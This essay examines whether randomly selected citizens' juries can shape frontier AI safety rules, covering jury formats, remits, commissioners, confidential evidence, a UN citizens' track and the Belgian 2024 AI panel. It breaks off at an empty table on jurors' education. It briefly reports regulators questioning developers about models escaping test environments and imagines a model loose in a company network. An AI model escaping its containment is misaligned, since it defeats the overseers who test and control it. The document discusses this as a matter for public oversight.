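# Citizens' juries on AI: can randomly selected panels write rules that governments adopt?

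## What a citizens' jury is and what would count as success

A citizens' jury is a group, usually of a dozen to a few dozen people, chosen by lottery to study a public question and write recommendations on it. A public body, called the commissioner, orders the jury, sets its remit and receives its report. The remit is the question the jurors are asked and the limits on what they may recommend. Over several days, the jurors hear and question witnesses, debate the question with a facilitator's help and agree on a text. The text is advisory, so the commissioner can ignore it.

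Sortition means choosing people for a public task by lottery. Scholars call a panel chosen this way a mini-public if it is meant to mirror the population on a small scale. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Organisers invite a random sample of roughly 10,000 to 30,000 people and draw the panel by lot from those who say yes. They also stratify the draw, which means adjusting it so that the panel resembles the population in traits such as age, gender and social class. *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual from DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes such panels, cites an OECD count of 733 processes between 1986 and October 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of them.

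### Juries, assemblies and polls

Like a trial jury, a citizens' jury consists of lay people who hear evidence before they decide. But it proposes policy for everyone rather than settling a single case, and its proposals bind nobody, whereas a trial jury's verdict binds the parties. Taking part is also voluntary, unlike trial jury service, which the law compels.

Opinion polls and citizens' juries both use random samples but have little else in common. A poll measures what people think now, including people who have never thought about the issue, and its respondents don't hear witnesses or meet one another.

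James Fishkin of Stanford University developed the deliberative poll in 1988. Participants fill in a survey, question experts, discuss the issue in small groups and then fill in a survey again. The result is the measured change in their opinions, and they write no joint report. This produces cleaner data than a jury does, but participants can only answer the questions that the organisers thought of, so the results will not include the best rule for AI developers if the questionnaire omits it.

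The consensus conference is the closest precedent for a jury on AI, because organisers have used it largely for new technologies. The Danish Board of Technology devised it in 1987. About sixteen lay people spend a preparatory weekend learning about the subject and writing questions for a panel of experts. After questioning the experts, they write recommendations, on which they usually have to reach consensus. On the last day they present the text to experts and politicians, with the press present.

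A citizens' assembly is larger than a citizens' jury, often with 50 to 200 members, and runs for longer. Governments have mostly used assemblies for constitutional questions. *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė's chapter in an OECD study, gives averages for each format from data up to 2020.

| Format | Average size | Average meeting time | First to last meeting | Output |
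|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 days | 5 weeks | Joint recommendations |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 days | 47 weeks | Detailed joint recommendations |
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 days | 2 weeks | Joint recommendations, usually by consensus |
| Planning cell | 24 | 3.2 days | Consecutive days | Joint citizens' report |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 days | Consecutive days | Opinions before and after |

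The averages are limited evidence because the figure for assemblies comes from six cases and the study covers only panels that a public authority commissioned. That excludes most deliberative polls, which academics usually ran as experiments. Companies and charities can also commission panels, but in those cases no government has agreed even to receive the report.

A panel's label is a poor guide to what kind of panel it is. Britain had a wave of citizens' juries in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and they got a bad reputation for weak design and little effect. Česnulaitytė thinks this is one likely reason why British organisers now prefer "assembly", even for panels with the size and length of a jury. She reclassified five self-described assemblies, three British and two Canadian, as juries. The things that matter in judging a panel are how many people sat on it, for how many days, and what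 they were asked to produce.

### Two inventors

Ned Crosby, an American political scientist, thought of the citizens' jury in 1971 while writing a doctoral thesis on social ethics. According to the Jefferson Center's *Our History*, he wanted a process that would help citizens discuss policy or evaluate candidates with more reason and empathy. He founded the Jefferson Center in 1974 to refine the idea and ran the first jury that year.

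Peter Dienel, a professor at the University of Wuppertal in Germany, developed a similar method, the planning cell, slightly earlier than Crosby. Crosby's obituary of him, *Peter C. Dienel* (2007), dates the idea to 1969 or 1970 and the first planning cell to 1971. Dienel meant it for urban planning. A planning cell has about two dozen members, who discuss in small groups without a facilitator, and organisers usually run several cells in parallel on the same problem. The two men worked independently, and Crosby first learned of Dienel's work in 1985, when Dienel wrote to him.

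Crosby's juries had 12 to 24 members and met for three to six days in a row. In the late 2000s, organisers in Canada and Australia, at first unaware of each other, began using larger juries of about 36 to 45 members. They spread the meetings over several weekends because they thought people needed time between sessions to learn. Many later juries follow that pattern.

Chwalisz, writing for the OECD, notes that academics and civil society groups developed the first models and that public authorities began using them only later. This history shaped the design. Crosby and Dienel designed ways to help ordinary people reason together about policy, but neither format obliges an authority to do anything with the result.

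### What frontier AI safety rules are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop them. Frontier AI safety rules are duties that governments place on those companies, or that the companies accept, to prevent severe harm. Typical duties are to test a model for dangerous abilities, let outsiders check the company's precautions and report serious incidents. Rules on how employers may use hiring software, or on labelling fake videos, belong to AI law more broadly.

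The European Union's rules are the strictest. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Legislators postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026, but the power to fine these providers took effect on schedule, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

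So far the Office has only asked questions, starting with its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In early November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that such requests always come first and that investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

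Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modelled on similar bills in California and New York. Once it takes effect, the largest developers will have to assess catastrophic risks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. The law also requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028 according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

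The FRONTIER Act, still pending in Congress at the end of November 2026, could interfere with the Illinois law. It would bar new duties on AI developers in the areas that law covers: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of the bill's two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

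The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary commitment signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them. The companies promised to monitor their models through internal teams, hire outside auditors and have a board committee oversee both. On 3 December they agreed with the administration to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A company that misses these deadlines does not break any law.

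All of these texts contain choices that are partly technical and partly judgements about how much danger people should have to live with. SB 315 treats a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, according to CBS News' *with new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Somebody had to choose 50 rather than 5 or 500, and 72 hours rather than a week. Choices like these are well suited to a jury on AI.

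### Five steps from report to practice

Commissioners and organisers often describe a jury as a success because the government "welcomed" its report. That word can cover almost anything. A scale of five steps gives a better reading of what happened to a recommendation:

1. **Received.** The commissioner takes delivery of the report.
2. **Answered in writing.** The commissioner replies to the recommendation and gives reasons.
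3. **Accepted in words.** A minister, parliament or council agrees with it or promises to act.
4. **Written into law or guidance.** A statute, regulation, official guideline or budget contains the substance of it.
5. **Carried out.** Officials apply the rule, the people it covers comply, or the money reaches its purpose.

Adoption begins at step four, so a reply or a promise does not count. A company copying a recommendation into its own safety policy does not count either, since the company can delete it without asking anyone.

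The German federal government once commissioned Dienel's institute to run more than two dozen planning cells across the country on the future of energy production. Another party took power as the project ended, and by Crosby's account the results were ignored. The project reached only step one, though Crosby believed it was the largest exercise of its kind. Ireland has made step two part of its procedure. A parliamentary committee reviews an assembly's recommendations and reports to the government, and Kyi and colleagues note that authorities may have to give reasons for what they reject.

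Success rates measured at step three tend to overstate success. The G1000 is a Dutch format that brings hundreds of residents together to plan the future of a town, and Česnulaitytė reports that local and regional councils had fully accepted every one of its decisions. That record doesn't show what the councils then built, funded or changed. The South Korean government went further than acceptance in 2017, when it convened 471 citizens for a three-day deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They favoured resuming, and the government did so.

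The scale applies to individual recommendations, because a government can enact five proposals from a report and ignore the other twenty. Each rating also needs a date, because a recommendation's position can change. In August 2026, the Illinois audit rule was at step four, with more than a year to go before the first audit could move it to step five. A low position doesn't prove bad faith. A government that rejects a poor recommendation and explains why has stopped at step two, and that may be the right decision.

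### Adoption without influence

A government can fully adopt a jury's recommendation without the jury having had any influence. Influence here means adoption that would not have happened, or not in the same form, without the jury. Suppose a ministry announces in March that AI developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. In May a jury hears evidence, some of it from the ministry's officials, and recommends a 72-hour deadline. Parliament passes the deadline in the autumn and the ministry enforces it. The recommendation has been fully adopted, but the jury did not influence the deadline, because the ministry would have done the same without it. Now suppose the jury had also asked for a 24-hour limit where lives are at risk, which nobody in the ministry had planned, and Parliament added it. The jury would have influenced that part of the law.

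Influence is much harder to establish than adoption. A researcher can check for adoption by looking for the jury's recommendation in a statute, but establishing influence requires working out what the government would have done without the jury, mostly from plans and drafts that predate it. Interviews with officials are of limited help because officials who paid for a jury have a reason to say it mattered. The South Korean case is unusually clear because the government had left the decision to the panel in advance.

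Critics use the term "citizenwashing" for using a panel to make it look as if the public consented to a decision that had already been made. Overlap between a jury's report and a ministry's plans does not prove citizenwashing, because jurors and officials who look at the same evidence will sometimes agree.

The case for letting juries help write frontier AI safety rules rests on three claims. The first is that lay panels can judge technical questions about frontier AI well enough to give useful advice after a few days of briefing. The second is that governments act on what juries recommend, which should be judged by juries' influence on policy. The third is that a jury's verdict gives safety rules a public mandate, meaning an authorisation that gives a government reason and political cover to act. DemocracyNext makes this third claim for AI when it says that lottery-selected panels can find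 common ground on "a clear political mandate". Any of the three can be true while the others are false. For example, ministers may ignore a capable jury's report, or enact the proposals of a jury that the public has never heard of.

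## Choosing the question, the commissioner and the moment

Before inviting any jurors, a commissioner makes choices that determine much of what the jury can achieve. Jurors can help answer questions about how much danger people will accept or who should pay to reduce it, but they have little to add to factual questions that can be answered by checking records such as log files. Most questions about frontier AI involve both, so the commissioner first has to separate the factual parts from the judgments.

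### Questions for jurors and questions for specialists

| Question | What the answer depends on | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk of a mass-casualty event is acceptable in return for a model's benefits? | How much danger people will accept | Jury |
| Must the developer prove that a model is safe, or the regulator that it is dangerous? | Which mistake people fear more | Jury |
| Who pays for audits, and for damage? | Fairness and likely cost | Jury, using economists' estimates |
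| What must a developer disclose? | The public's interest in knowing, set against security and trade secrets | Jury, with advice on what is dangerous to publish |
| Why did a model get out of its test environment? | Logs, code and experiments | Engineers |
| How many test runs does it take to detect a rare failure? | Statistics | Statisticians |
| Should the regulator block a model tonight? | Facts and values, under time pressure | Officials, within limits that a jury can help set beforehand |
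| Did the regulator act properly last year? | The record, measured against agreed limits | Jury, after investigators have reported |

A question that looks purely technical can contain a value judgement. Suppose a regulator wants to know how many times testers should run a model to check that it refuses to help build a weapon. Jurors can decide how rare a failure has to be, and how sure they want to be of catching a model that fails more often, but they shouldn't pick the number of runs. If they would tolerate at most one failure in 1,000 attempts and want 95 percent certainty, a statistician can calculate that the testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts has only about a 5 percent chance (0.999 to the power of 3,000) of getting through that many. If the jurors insist on one in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 runs, which will cost more.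 Specialists should judge whether the runs are independent and resemble real use, as the calculation assumes.

Kris Rose, a visiting fellow at Georgetown University who works at IBM and used to work at Meta, proposes a similar division of labour in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026). The public would define values and priorities, and experts would handle the technical implementation. Experts would also manage issues "beyond public view", such as national security. That exception is too wide for frontier AI. Attacks on computer networks and help with weapons are among the main dangers that safety rules address, so a government could take most of the subject away from a jury by calling it national security. Jurors could still decide how much secrecy a regulator may claim, because they don't need to see intelligence reports to do so.

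### Why jurors should not diagnose an incident

There are three reasons, of unequal strength, to keep juries away from technical incidents: they are too slow, they lack specialist knowledge, and the evidence may be hazardous to share.

A citizens' jury takes five weeks on average, plus the time to recruit jurors. That is too slow while engineers are dealing with a model that has got loose in a company's network, because they have only hours or days. The delay matters much less afterwards, since a thorough investigation can take months and a jury could sit in that time.

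A better reason is that jurors lack specialist knowledge. Finding the cause of an incident means reading code and running experiments, which a juror can't do after a few days of briefing. Jurors could listen to rival experts instead, as trial jurors do in cases about defective products. But a trial jury chooses between accounts that the parties have prepared, and if it can't decide, the burden of proof determines who loses. Engineers can't rely on a burden of proof, because they need the true cause to fix it.

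This objection applies only to diagnosis, not to whether jurors can understand technical evidence well enough to judge what rules should follow from it. Specialists often lack knowledge too. Rebecca Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, writes that policymakers are making consequential decisions with limited transparency and without verified measurements. Until reliable measurements exist, someone still has to decide what developers may do, and jurors are as entitled to a view on that as anyone.

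An investigator may need the exact instructions that got a model to help with an attack, but these are too hazardous to give to several dozen strangers. A jury writing disclosure rules can work from a description of what kind of harm the model made easier, how serious it was and how confident the testers are. The main drawback is that jurors can't check the description against the original, a problem that also arises with confidential evidence, discussed below.

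Emergencies need a different arrangement, because a decision to block a model is partly a value judgement but can't wait for a jury. A jury can help decide in advance what sort of evidence lets a regulator order a model offline, for how long, and when a court has to confirm the order. Officials then act within those limits, and a later jury can review whether they did, once investigators have established the facts. The second jury should have different members, since people who wrote the limits have a stake in finding that the limits worked. Jurors who know that the feared attack never came may judge a reasonable precaution too harshly, so they should begin with what the officials knew at the time.

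### From a slogan to a remit

"Should frontier AI be regulated?" is a poor question for a jury. The European Union and Illinois have already answered it, and a minister who receives a "yes" has learned nothing about what to put in a bill. To get a usable remit out of it, the commissioner should start from a decision that somebody is about to take. Suppose that a government plans a bill on the release of frontier models and has not settled what the bill will require. The remit might read:

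> The government will publish a bill on frontier AI next year. It will cover companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in this country. We ask the panel three questions. What should a developer have to show before it releases a new model? Who should check this, who should pay for the check, and how much of the result should the public see? When the evidence is unclear, should the release go ahead, wait, or go ahead with restrictions? The panel may recommend that the law require nothing new. We do not ask it to design tests or consider military systems.

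Jurors could answer the first question by saying that a developer need not show anything, must publish its test results, or must make a case that the model stays below some level of danger. Jurors who choose the last option have to specify the level, and could argue for a higher or lower number than the Illinois threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. A drafter could use an answer such as "the developer must show that the model gives no substantial new help to someone trying to kill more than 50 people". Specialists would then have to define "substantial" and design the tests.

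On the second question, the jurors can choose between the developer's own staff, an auditor the developer hires and a public body. A public body costs taxpayers money and may struggle to recruit people with the right skills. A hired auditor costs the state little, but depends for its income on the company it audits. The jurors might accept that dependence if a regulator picks the auditor and bills the company.

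The third question is about the burden of proof. A regulator can mistakenly let a dangerous model out, or hold back a safe one and deprive people of its benefits. If jurors think the first mistake is *r* times as bad as the second, the regulator should hold a model back whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). That threshold is 10 percent when *r* is 9 and 1 percent when *r* is 99. Experts estimate the probability, but jurors supply *r* because experts have no special authority over it. In practice, experts may be unable to give a probability, and jurors may refuse to weigh deaths against convenience as a ratio. The remit then needs a plain default, so it includes the question of what should happen when the evidence is unclear.

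### Remits that fail

A jury's question can be too broad for anyone to act on the answer. In the autumn of 2023, Connected by Data, a British non-profit that campaigns for a public say over data, convened a People's Panel on AI for a week alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports that the panel's recommendations began with a global governing body for AI that would bring together citizens, impartial experts and governments. No single government could have carried that out. Broad questions are useful early on, when a government doesn't yet know what worries people, but they tend to produce principles, and it is hard to establish later whether anyone adopted a principle.

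The question "Should developers report serious incidents within 48 or 72 hours?" is too narrow. Jurors could answer it in an afternoon, and the commissioner has already decided more important matters, such as which incidents count as serious and who reads the reports. A narrow question is defensible if the choice is consequential and still open, as it was when South Korea asked its citizens whether to finish building two nuclear reactors.

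The worst remit concerns a decision that the commissioner has already taken. It is often a question about communication, such as "How can the government build public trust in its AI plan?", which lets jurors influence only how the plan is explained. Commissioners can test for this before they start by writing down two different answers the jury might give and what they would do in response to each. If they would do the same thing in both cases, they don't need a jury.

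Jurors may also think the commissioner has asked the wrong question. A good remit lets them say so in a separate part of the report. The commissioner then still gets an answer to its question, and readers can see what the jurors would rather have discussed.

In 2019 and 2020, members of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate worked out how France should meet the government's emissions target while sharing the burden fairly. The target was fixed, but it left them plenty to decide. With an equivalent remit for AI, a panel would be given a safety goal from existing law and would decide who should bear the burden of reaching it.

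### Who should commission the jury

The same report can lead to a law or to nothing, depending on who receives it.

| Commissioner | What it can do with the report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Pass a law, question ministers | The majority may change before it acts |
| Ministry | Draft a bill, issue rules under existing law, spend its budget | Usually needs parliament for new duties, and may have fixed its plans already |
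| Regulator | Change guidance and enforcement priorities | Cannot go beyond the powers in its statute |
| International body | Put the report before many governments | Usually cannot compel a state or a company |
| Company | Change its own models and policies at once | Can reverse the change whenever it likes |
| Charity | Publish the report and campaign for it | Cannot carry out anything itself |

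For the bill in the worked remit, a parliamentary committee and the responsible ministry would be the best joint commissioners. The ministry can put the jury's answers into the draft, and the committee can ask the ministry why it left any out. A regulator is the better choice if the law already exists and the question is how to apply it.

Companies have the most direct control over AI models, and some have consulted the public on a large scale. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an August 2026 essay by the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, gives several examples. Meta's first Community Forum gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality online. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, collected principles from roughly 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas its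 outputs were less biased than those of the standard model. Despite this result, Anthropic did not use public input for the new constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. A small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a few outside experts.

A government can also be at the wrong level to act on a question. In the autumn of 2026 the Brussels region devoted its fourth citizens' climate assembly, with about 65 residents, to responsible and sustainable digital technology. The members write recommendations for the regional government on managing a fair digital transition (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). That remit suits the region because it can change its own purchasing and public services, whereas a question about when OpenAI may release a model would not have suited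 it.

### A promise to respond

Landemore asks governments for official standing, public funding and a commitment to act on the results. The commitment is the most important of these and the hardest to word. A British petition called for a national citizens' assembly on AI and demanded that the government enact every recommendation. It closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*.

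A government shouldn't promise in advance to adopt a jury's proposals on a subject as wide as AI. Some of them may contradict each other or cost more than the government has, and it can't promise how parliament will vote. A vaguer promise to "consider" the report commits it to almost nothing. Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam studied online participation schemes in the United States and Singapore. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, they warn that such schemes can attract people without giving them real influence unless an institution has committed itself.

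A government can promise a procedure and keep its word. It should publish the promise before the jury's first session, and include:

- the office that will reply, by title, so that a change of minister doesn't cancel the duty;
- a date for the reply, for instance three months after the report;
- a separate answer to every recommendation (accepted, accepted in part or rejected), with reasons;
- for each accepted recommendation, the law, guidance or budget that will carry it out and the official responsible;
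- a list of what the government has already decided and will not reopen;
- an undertaking not to settle the jury's question while the jury is sitting;
- a progress report after a year, which an independent body writes and the jurors can discuss in public.

These steps don't force a government to adopt anything, but they make it harder to drop a recommendation quietly, and they leave a record that researchers can use to study whether the jury influenced policy. Ministers will dislike the promise to wait most, and with AI they may have good reason. They can keep an exception for emergencies if they explain to the jurors what they did and why.

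### Picking the moment

The best time for a jury is after a government has accepted that it must make a decision and before its lawyers have drafted the rules. If a ministry wants to publish a bill in October and needs four months to write it, the jury has to report by the beginning of June. The meetings take five weeks, and recruiting jurors and finding witnesses takes perhaps three months, so the commissioner has to agree the remit by late January. If the commissioner starts in May because the bill has begun to attract attention, the jury will be commenting on a finished text.

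The People's Panel of 2023 followed the summit while it was happening, which helped the members learn and drew attention to their work. But the governments published their joint declaration on the summit's first day, before the panel had presented its recommendations. A panel that wants to influence a summit has to finish months earlier, while officials are still negotiating the text.

### Models change faster than juries sit

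A leading AI company can release several models in the 47 weeks that an average citizens' assembly lasts. The remit can partly address this by asking for rules about who has to prove what, which can outlast many generations of models, instead of rules about a particular model or test, which will age quickly. DemocracyNext counts slowness as a possible advantage, because deliberation may slow things down just enough for decisions to take safety into account. That only works if developers also wait, and a jury has no power to make them.

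Another remedy is a standing assembly, a permanent body that can return to the subject as it changes. The best-known recent call for one in Britain is in the University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026). In March 2026 the university held a one-day event with 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. They worked in thirteen groups, each of which wrote three policy proposals, and several groups independently asked for a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. The university then proposed the assembly to the UK government, with itself as "institutional partner".

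That origin limits what the recommendation can prove. The participants were stakeholders, not people chosen by lottery. The university wrote the final recommendations, which it says the discussions shaped, and it would gain work and standing if this one were adopted. It did not specify the assembly's size, term of office or budget. The University of Edinburgh's announcement, *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, cites a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 60 percent of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. People who feel that way may still prefer a stronger regulator or a different government to a permanent assembly.

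A more detailed American plan shows what permanence would involve. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* outlines a nationally representative council of 100 people who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select three AI constitutions from a pool, drawn partly from the leading AI companies, rather than write their own. If the briefing were full-time, the state would pay for 25 person-years of learning before the council decided anything. Many people with jobs or small children couldn't take part, so the council would be less representative. Over two years, members would also get to know the experts and lobbyists around them and lose some of the independence that a lottery is meant to provide. Experts from government and industry would compile the training material, so the companies would influence what members learn as well as supply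 some of the constitutions they choose from.

Replacing a third of the members every few months would reduce the risk of capture but require more briefing. A cheaper option is to keep a small permanent office and recruit a new panel for each question. The office can hold a list of willing people and tested introductory materials, which saves time on everything except the deliberation.

Antoine Vergne, an advocate of government by lottery, prefers several panels that can meet again at short notice. In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, he proposes parallel juries on safety review, economic change, rights and global resources, with a "meta-jury" to resolve conflicts between them. He argues that such panels can keep up with technological change. His main example, the French climate convention, doesn't support this very well because it needed seven long weekends. The People's Panel finished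 in a week, but its output was general. Parallel juries would also leave the hardest trade-offs, such as safety against jobs, to a meta-jury that had not heard all the evidence. If panels are quick and cheap, a minister who dislikes one verdict can also order another.

For most rules, it is more practical to recall the original jurors for a day or two when an event specified in advance occurs, such as a new model passing a danger level they had treated as hypothetical. They already know the subject and can say whether their recommendation still stands. After two or three years, too many will have dropped out, and the commissioner should draw a new panel.

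Because time is short, Landemore proposes starting without a lottery. AI companies would use their chatbots to consult the public worldwide and produce draft principles within months. People would then test the draft in online discussions with each other, and national assemblies and a global one could later amend or replace it. In 2025 Anthropic showed that such a consultation is feasible, when an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a week. But a product's users do not represent humanity, and Landemore concedes that the resulting text would have limited legitimacy. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of the 88 countries surveyed, so their summaries could distort what people had told them. The first draft would influence every later one, and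 the companies that the rules are supposed to restrain would run the process that produces it.

### Confidential evidence

Developers hold much of the best evidence about frontier models. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing access to their systems, much like an employee's. But Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, point out in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) that the companies would engage these evaluators and define the danger levels they measure against. Landemore and Tang worry mainly that this won't reassure a rival company or country. A jury that relied on the evaluators' reports would have the same reason to doubt them.

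A commissioner could restrict the jury to public evidence. That is cheap and open, but the jurors then depend on what companies have chosen to publish. Or it could have the jurors sign confidentiality agreements and, for the most sensitive material, undergo security checks. Those checks would exclude some people selected by lottery, and the remaining jurors couldn't fully explain their reasons to the public. That is a serious drawback, since the exercise relies on citizens persuading other citizens.

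An independent go-between, appointed and paid by the regulator, is usually better. This person reads the confidential files, writes a summary without hazardous details, and answers the jurors' questions as far as the law allows. The jurors still have to trust the go-between, and the state has to find one who understands the material and doesn't hope for a job at the company. The summary should therefore list what the company withheld.

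The jury can also address secrecy in its recommendations. It might recommend that the regulator treat any evidence a developer refuses to show it as missing. Under a strict burden of proof, the developer could then keep its secrets, but its release would be delayed.

### Developers in other countries

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, and most governments that might hold a jury can't tell them how to build a model. But governments can set conditions for selling it in their countries, as the European Union does. The University of Edinburgh proposes making market access conditional on compliance in the same way for child safety. A small country can also set conditions, but a company may decide that the market is too small to justify meeting them and withhold the product. Jurors should hear what the country would lose in that case before they vote. A government can also refuse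 to buy from companies that don't meet the jury's conditions, which requires no new powers.

Neither measure protects a country from a dangerous model that a company releases somewhere else. That protection requires agreement between governments, which Landemore and Tang argue citizens could help them reach. They compare the race between companies, and between the United States and China, to the stag hunt in game theory. Hunters who stay together catch a stag. A hunter who breaks away is sure to get a hare, which is a smaller meal, and the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so each will stay if he trusts the others to. On this view, developers and governments would accept a slower pace if they could be sure that their rivals had too, which requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Landemore and Tang propose that this witness be a citizens' assembly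 that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and states.

The argument depends on what governments want, because one that would rather lead than share a safe pace will break away even when it trusts the others, and no witness can change that. Independence is also hard to arrange. Organisers would need permission to select people by lot in China and some guarantee that those jurors could speak freely, and the Chinese government would have to believe that Western organisers hadn't steered the result. Jurors also can't inspect data centres, so specialists would still have to do the verification.

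### A citizens' track at the United Nations

The most developed international plan is more modest. Through a campaign called the Citizens' Track, a group of non-profits and universities wants to give the public a regular place in the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, had more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Experts already have a fixed place in it through a scientific panel of 40 members, which reports on the evidence every year.

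Its white paper appeared on the day the Dialogue opened. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes a design in which local groups hold "community assemblies" and international bodies set up their own public engagement. The two are connected by "docking points", places in the official process where decision-makers hear and respond to what the assemblies have produced. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks leaders to create docking points and funders to pay for local assemblies and cross-border deliberation.

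The idea draws on earlier proposals. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, called for a global assembly on AI. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, wrote that a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly was being set up with an initial focus on climate and the COP30 summit. They hoped it would later educate and involve millions of people in AI governance. A citizens' track on climate started at COP30 in November 2025. The website of the Citizens' Track on AI now lists the Global Citizens' Assembly as a supporter of the AI campaign.

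In March 2026 the Swiss foreign ministry's Democracy Section partnered in the first of a series of preparatory workshops (Connected by Data, *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central*, 2026). This support is useful because Geneva will host the next global AI summit in 2027. The Track aimed to hold hundreds of community assemblies before the next Dialogue, but by the end of July it had no dedicated budget for its next steps (Connected by Data, *Tim weeknotes*, 2026). In September it was still designing the toolkit for the assemblies, with workshops online and in the United States. The next Dialogue takes place in New York in May 2027 (United Nations, 2026), which leaves little time to raise money, run the assemblies and combine their results.

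The assemblies are also a looser format than a citizens' jury. The Track invites interested organisations to run them, so participants may be people a local group already knows. Hundreds of such meetings could bring in experiences that a single global panel of a hundred people would miss, but they would not form a representative sample. Whoever condenses hundreds of reports in many languages into a few pages for diplomats would also have more influence than any participant. Davies is considering a common multilingual format for describing the processes and their outputs, which would at least let outsiders check the summary against the originals.

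Even a perfect docking point would connect the assemblies to a body that has little power and can't impose duties on a developer. The Dialogue's purpose is to give governments and stakeholders "an inclusive space" to deliberate (quoted in Aneja and Gupta, 2026, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). A recommendation could get a written answer or a minister's praise there, but a national parliament or the European Union would still have to write it into law. Governments that support the Track could shorten the route to law by promising, before May 2027, that a named ministry at home will answer the assemblies' recommendations one by one.

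## Drawing the jurors by lot

Organisers choose jurors in two lotteries because most people picked at random would refuse to come. The first lottery decides who is invited, and the second picks the jurors from those who accept. Because some groups accept more readily than others, the second lottery has quotas, which set a minimum and maximum number of seats for groups such as women or people without a degree. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, put typical response rates at 2 to 5 percent, so the second lottery draws from a small, self-chosen part of the public.

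### The Belgian AI panel of 2024

While Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024, its government convened 60 people for three weekends to discuss the future of AI in Europe. They produced nine key messages. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) documents the recruitment in detail in its report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*.

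On 9 January the organisers sent 16,200 letters, divided among the provinces roughly by population. They sent two groups more letters than their share of the population would justify. Half of the letters went to people in a less favourable socioeconomic situation, who are less likely to accept. A third went to people aged 16 to 24, many of whom could vote in a European election for the first time that year.

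The organisers used extra letters to make up for refusals among poorer people and to give young people more seats than their share of the population. People aged 16 to 24 took 23 of the 60 seats, or 38 percent, although all Belgians up to the age of 25, including children, make up only 28 percent of the population. Those extra seats could have decided a close vote.

The report counts 1,170 enrolments, a response rate of 7.22 percent, which was higher than the organisers had expected. (The website of the foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, gives 1,070, which would make it 6.6 percent.) On 29 January the organisers drew the 60 members, balancing the panel by language, region, age, sex, socioeconomic situation, origin and eligibility to vote in the European elections. About one volunteer in twenty got a seat. The result by level of education was:

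| Highest level of education | Seats | Share of the panel | Target share | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
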